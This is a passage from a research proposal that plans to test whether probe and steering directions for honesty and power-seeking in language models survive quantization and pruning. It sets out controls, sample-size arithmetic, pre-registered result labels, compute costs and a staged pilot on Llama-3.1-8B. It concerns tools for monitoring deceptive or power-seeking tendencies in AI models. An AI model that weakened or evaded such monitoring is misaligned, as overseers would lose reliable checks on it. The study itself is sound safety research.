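At 50% sparsity, a pruned model takes 9 bits per weight, close to INT8. Matching the size of a 4-bit model would take 81% sparsity, which would ruin most models, so comparisons at equal size are practical only near 8 bits. The second comparison would set each pruning rule's sparsity so that the pruned model's average task accuracy is within one point of the 3-bit GPTQ model's. If the pruned models still lose more of the honesty direction than the GPTQ model, general damage can't explain the difference.

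The proposed study can include a control with no compression by sending unrounded weights through all the loading and prompting code. *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026) included a similar control, which should produce the same distribution of text as the original model. It exposed two software faults that would otherwise have looked like changes in quality. In the proposed study, the control might reveal the kind of formatting difference that could explain some of Kadadekar's large drops in refusal.

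The study also needs cases where transfer should fail, such as a LoRA-trained copy of the model, since that kind of training often broke Duan's transferred probes, and copies of the original vector rotated by 20, 45 and 70 degrees in random directions. The tests must be able to detect the effect of a 70-degree rotation before they can establish that a direction survived.

### Number of test items

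Suppose a probe is right about 90% of the time, and a change of up to 3 points is acceptable. With 200 separate items for each model, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is

√(0.9 × 0.1/200 + 0.9 × 0.1/200) = 0.03

or 3 points. A 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors each way, or 4.9 points. It is almost 10 points wide and can't fit into a range of 6, so this test can never show equivalence, even if compression changes nothing.

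Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, gives a formula for the number needed in each group when the true difference is zero:

n = 2(z₁ + z₂)² / Δ²

Here Δ is the margin divided by the standard deviation of a single result. With 90% accuracy the standard deviation is 0.30, so Δ is 0.03/0.30 = 0.1. For a 90% interval z₁ is 1.645, and for an 80% chance of success z₂ is 1.282, because the 20% chance of missing the range is split evenly between its two sides. The formula gives 1,713 items per model.

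At that size, the interval extends 1.7 points each way, so the measured difference must be within 1.3 points of zero to show equivalence. This happens 80% of the time if compression has no effect. If the true loss is 1 point, which is still acceptable, the chance falls to about 61%.

Giving both models the same items reduces the number. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing models question by question, because they tend to find the same questions hard. Items that both models get right or both get wrong add no noise to the difference. Only the share ψ on which exactly one model is right matters, and the number of items becomes

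n = (z₁ + z₂)² ψ / 0.03² ≈ 9,500ψ

A formula in *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* gives a ψ between 0 and 18% for two tests that are each 90% accurate, with 18% corresponding to unrelated errors. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) reports that 4-bit quantization changed 3% to 8% of the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2's answers from right to wrong or the reverse, and that smaller models usually changed more.

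| Items on which exactly one model is right | Correlation between the models' results | Items needed |
|---|---|---|
| 18% | 0 | 1,713 |
| 8% | 0.56 | 762 |
| 6% | 0.67 | 571 |
| 3% | 0.83 | 286 |

The last row is optimistic, because fewer than ten of the 286 items would distinguish the models, which is too few for the normal approximation. Even with pairing, 200 items are not enough, because at 6% disagreement the interval extends 2.8 points each way and fits only if the two models answer almost exactly the same number of items correctly.

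The number of test items needed also depends on how many comparisons have to succeed. If an experimenter wants to show that a direction survives in six independent comparisons, and each has an 80% chance of success, all six succeed only 26% of the time. Raising the joint chance to 80% takes about 930 items at 6% disagreement, so the proposed test set has 1,000.

Steering needs more data because it compares two differences:

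change = (steered − unsteered, compressed) − (steered − unsteered, original)

Suppose steering raises the share of honest answers from 54% to 79%, and the acceptable change is a fifth of this effect, or 5 points. If the four results for each question were uncorrelated, the test would need about 2,800 questions. With a correlation of 0.5 between them, it would need about 1,400, slightly fewer than MASK contains. If too few questions remain after the check for shared beliefs, generating several answers to each one can help. In one of Miller's examples, a second answer reduces the variance by a third.

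Different wordings of a question don't count as independent items. Miller found that accounting for related questions could triple the standard error, and Kaplan therefore resampled whole questions together with all their wordings. Based on Kaplan's figures for Llama, it would take about 90 to 150 basic questions, instead of 30, to show that two models differ by less than 5 points on self-interest. Comparing two steering effects could take up to 300. A better judge would help much less than more questions, since the judge caused only 2% to 16% of the variability.

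### Labels fixed in advance

Before collecting data, the experimenter should publish the rules for labeling each result. In the table, a result is "within the margin" if its whole 90% interval lies inside the margin, and "below the margin" if the whole interval lies below it.

| Label | Reading, with a margin of ±3 points | Steering, with a margin of 80% to 120% of the original effect |
|---|---|---|
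| Survival | Transferred probe within the margin at its old threshold | Transferred vector within the margin |
| Shift | Transferred probe below the margin at its old threshold but within it at a new one | Does not apply |
| Rotation that refitting repairs | Transferred probe below the margin at both thresholds, refitted probe within it | Transferred vector below the margin, refitted vector within it |
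| Loss | Transferred and refitted probes below the margin, also at other sites | Both vectors below the margin, also at other sites |
| Inconclusive | Any other result | Any other result |

A direction should be classified as rotated only if it also fails in reverse transfer. If reverse transfer works, refitting has repaired a partial loss of signal, and the experimenter should report a partial loss rather than a rotation.

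A statistically significant difference can still count as survival. If the interval runs from −1.8 to −0.2 points, accuracy has almost certainly dropped, but by less than the chosen limit. Bhandari and Wade registered a similar rule with the labels Equivalent, Meaningfully Worse and Inconclusive.

Their records also show why a plan needs a sample-size calculation. They fixed the first version of their plan on June 24, 2026. Five days later they revised it to pool results from many combinations of model and behavior, after calculating that a single combination had almost no chance of showing equivalence at a realistic sample size. They also published a dated list of later changes. One of these, a correction to the program that read the models' math answers, changed the scores of 1,644 answers. The proposed study should test its scoring programs on trial data first and keep a similar list.

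The plan should name six main comparisons for each model (honesty and power-seeking, each under NF4, 4-bit GPTQ and 50% Wanda) and record a numerical prediction for each comparison. In his study of output quality, Kaplan wrote such predictions into the analysis program before generating any text. The two conditions with known damage turned out about twice as bad as he had predicted, which would have been harder for him to notice without a written forecast.

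### Computing needs

The controls that alter the weights add 16 versions to the 19 compressed ones: nine with random noise, four with different calibration text and three pruned models matched on ability. The estimate below leaves out the smaller checks. Nearly all the compute goes to steering, because reading only requires the models to process existing text.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Main test, for each version and concept: one unsteered run and three steered cells, 1,500 replies each | 6,000 replies |
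| Effect at five strengths in the three cells, 200 replies each | 3,000 replies |
| Tokens for these replies, at 300 per reply | 2.7 million |
| Tokens for 500 math problems in four conditions | 0.6 million |
| Total for four concepts, 35 versions and two models | 924 million |

A single 80-gigabyte graphics processor that generates 2,000 tokens per second would need about 130 hours to generate the replies. Scoring about 1.3 million replies on honesty and power-seeking with a 70-billion-parameter judge might take another 75 hours. AQLM could add about 60 hours if no suitable 2-bit versions are available. With the other compression methods and a smaller set of runs with reasoning on, the total is around 300 GPU-hours. At an assumed $3 per hour, this would cost about $900, or $1,800 if everything has to run twice. Writing and checking the test questions would probably take more effort than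 running the models.

### A cheaper first experiment

A much smaller experiment, using only Llama-3.1-8B and three compressed copies, could remove most of the uncertainty about whether the honesty direction survives compression. The copies would be made with NF4, which is the easiest case; 4-bit GPTQ, to test the effect of calibration text; and 50% Wanda, to test whether the direction transfers to a pruned model.

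The experimenter first checks whether the honesty vector reads and steers the original model. If it fails, the experimenter must find a better vector before testing compression. If it works, the next step is the reading test on 1,000 items, which takes minutes. Running all four cells for the three copies on 1,500 MASK questions takes 14 runs and about 6.3 million tokens, or about three and a half hours at 500 tokens per second. The 16-bit model takes about 16 gigabytes and fits on a 24-gigabyte consumer card such as the RTX 4090s that Bhandari and Wade used. Makarov worked with 2-billion-parameter models on an 8-gigabyte card.

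The results would determine what to run next:

1. Repeat the reading test for power-seeking, which costs almost nothing extra, and add steering if the vector works in the original model.
2. If transfer succeeds in all three copies, go directly to 3-bit GPTQ, 2-bit AQLM and 65% sparsity to find where it breaks down.
3. If transfer fails in a copy, run the random-noise, calibration and matched-ability controls for that method before testing more levels.
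4. Repeat the six main comparisons on Qwen3.5-9B, with reasoning on and off.
5. Test honesty in a 4-bit copy of Llama-3.3-70B, where the steering effect on MASK is already known to be large, and then in a mixture-of-experts model.
6. Test power-seeking in agents that use tools, but only with vectors that have already changed the model's answers to direct questions.
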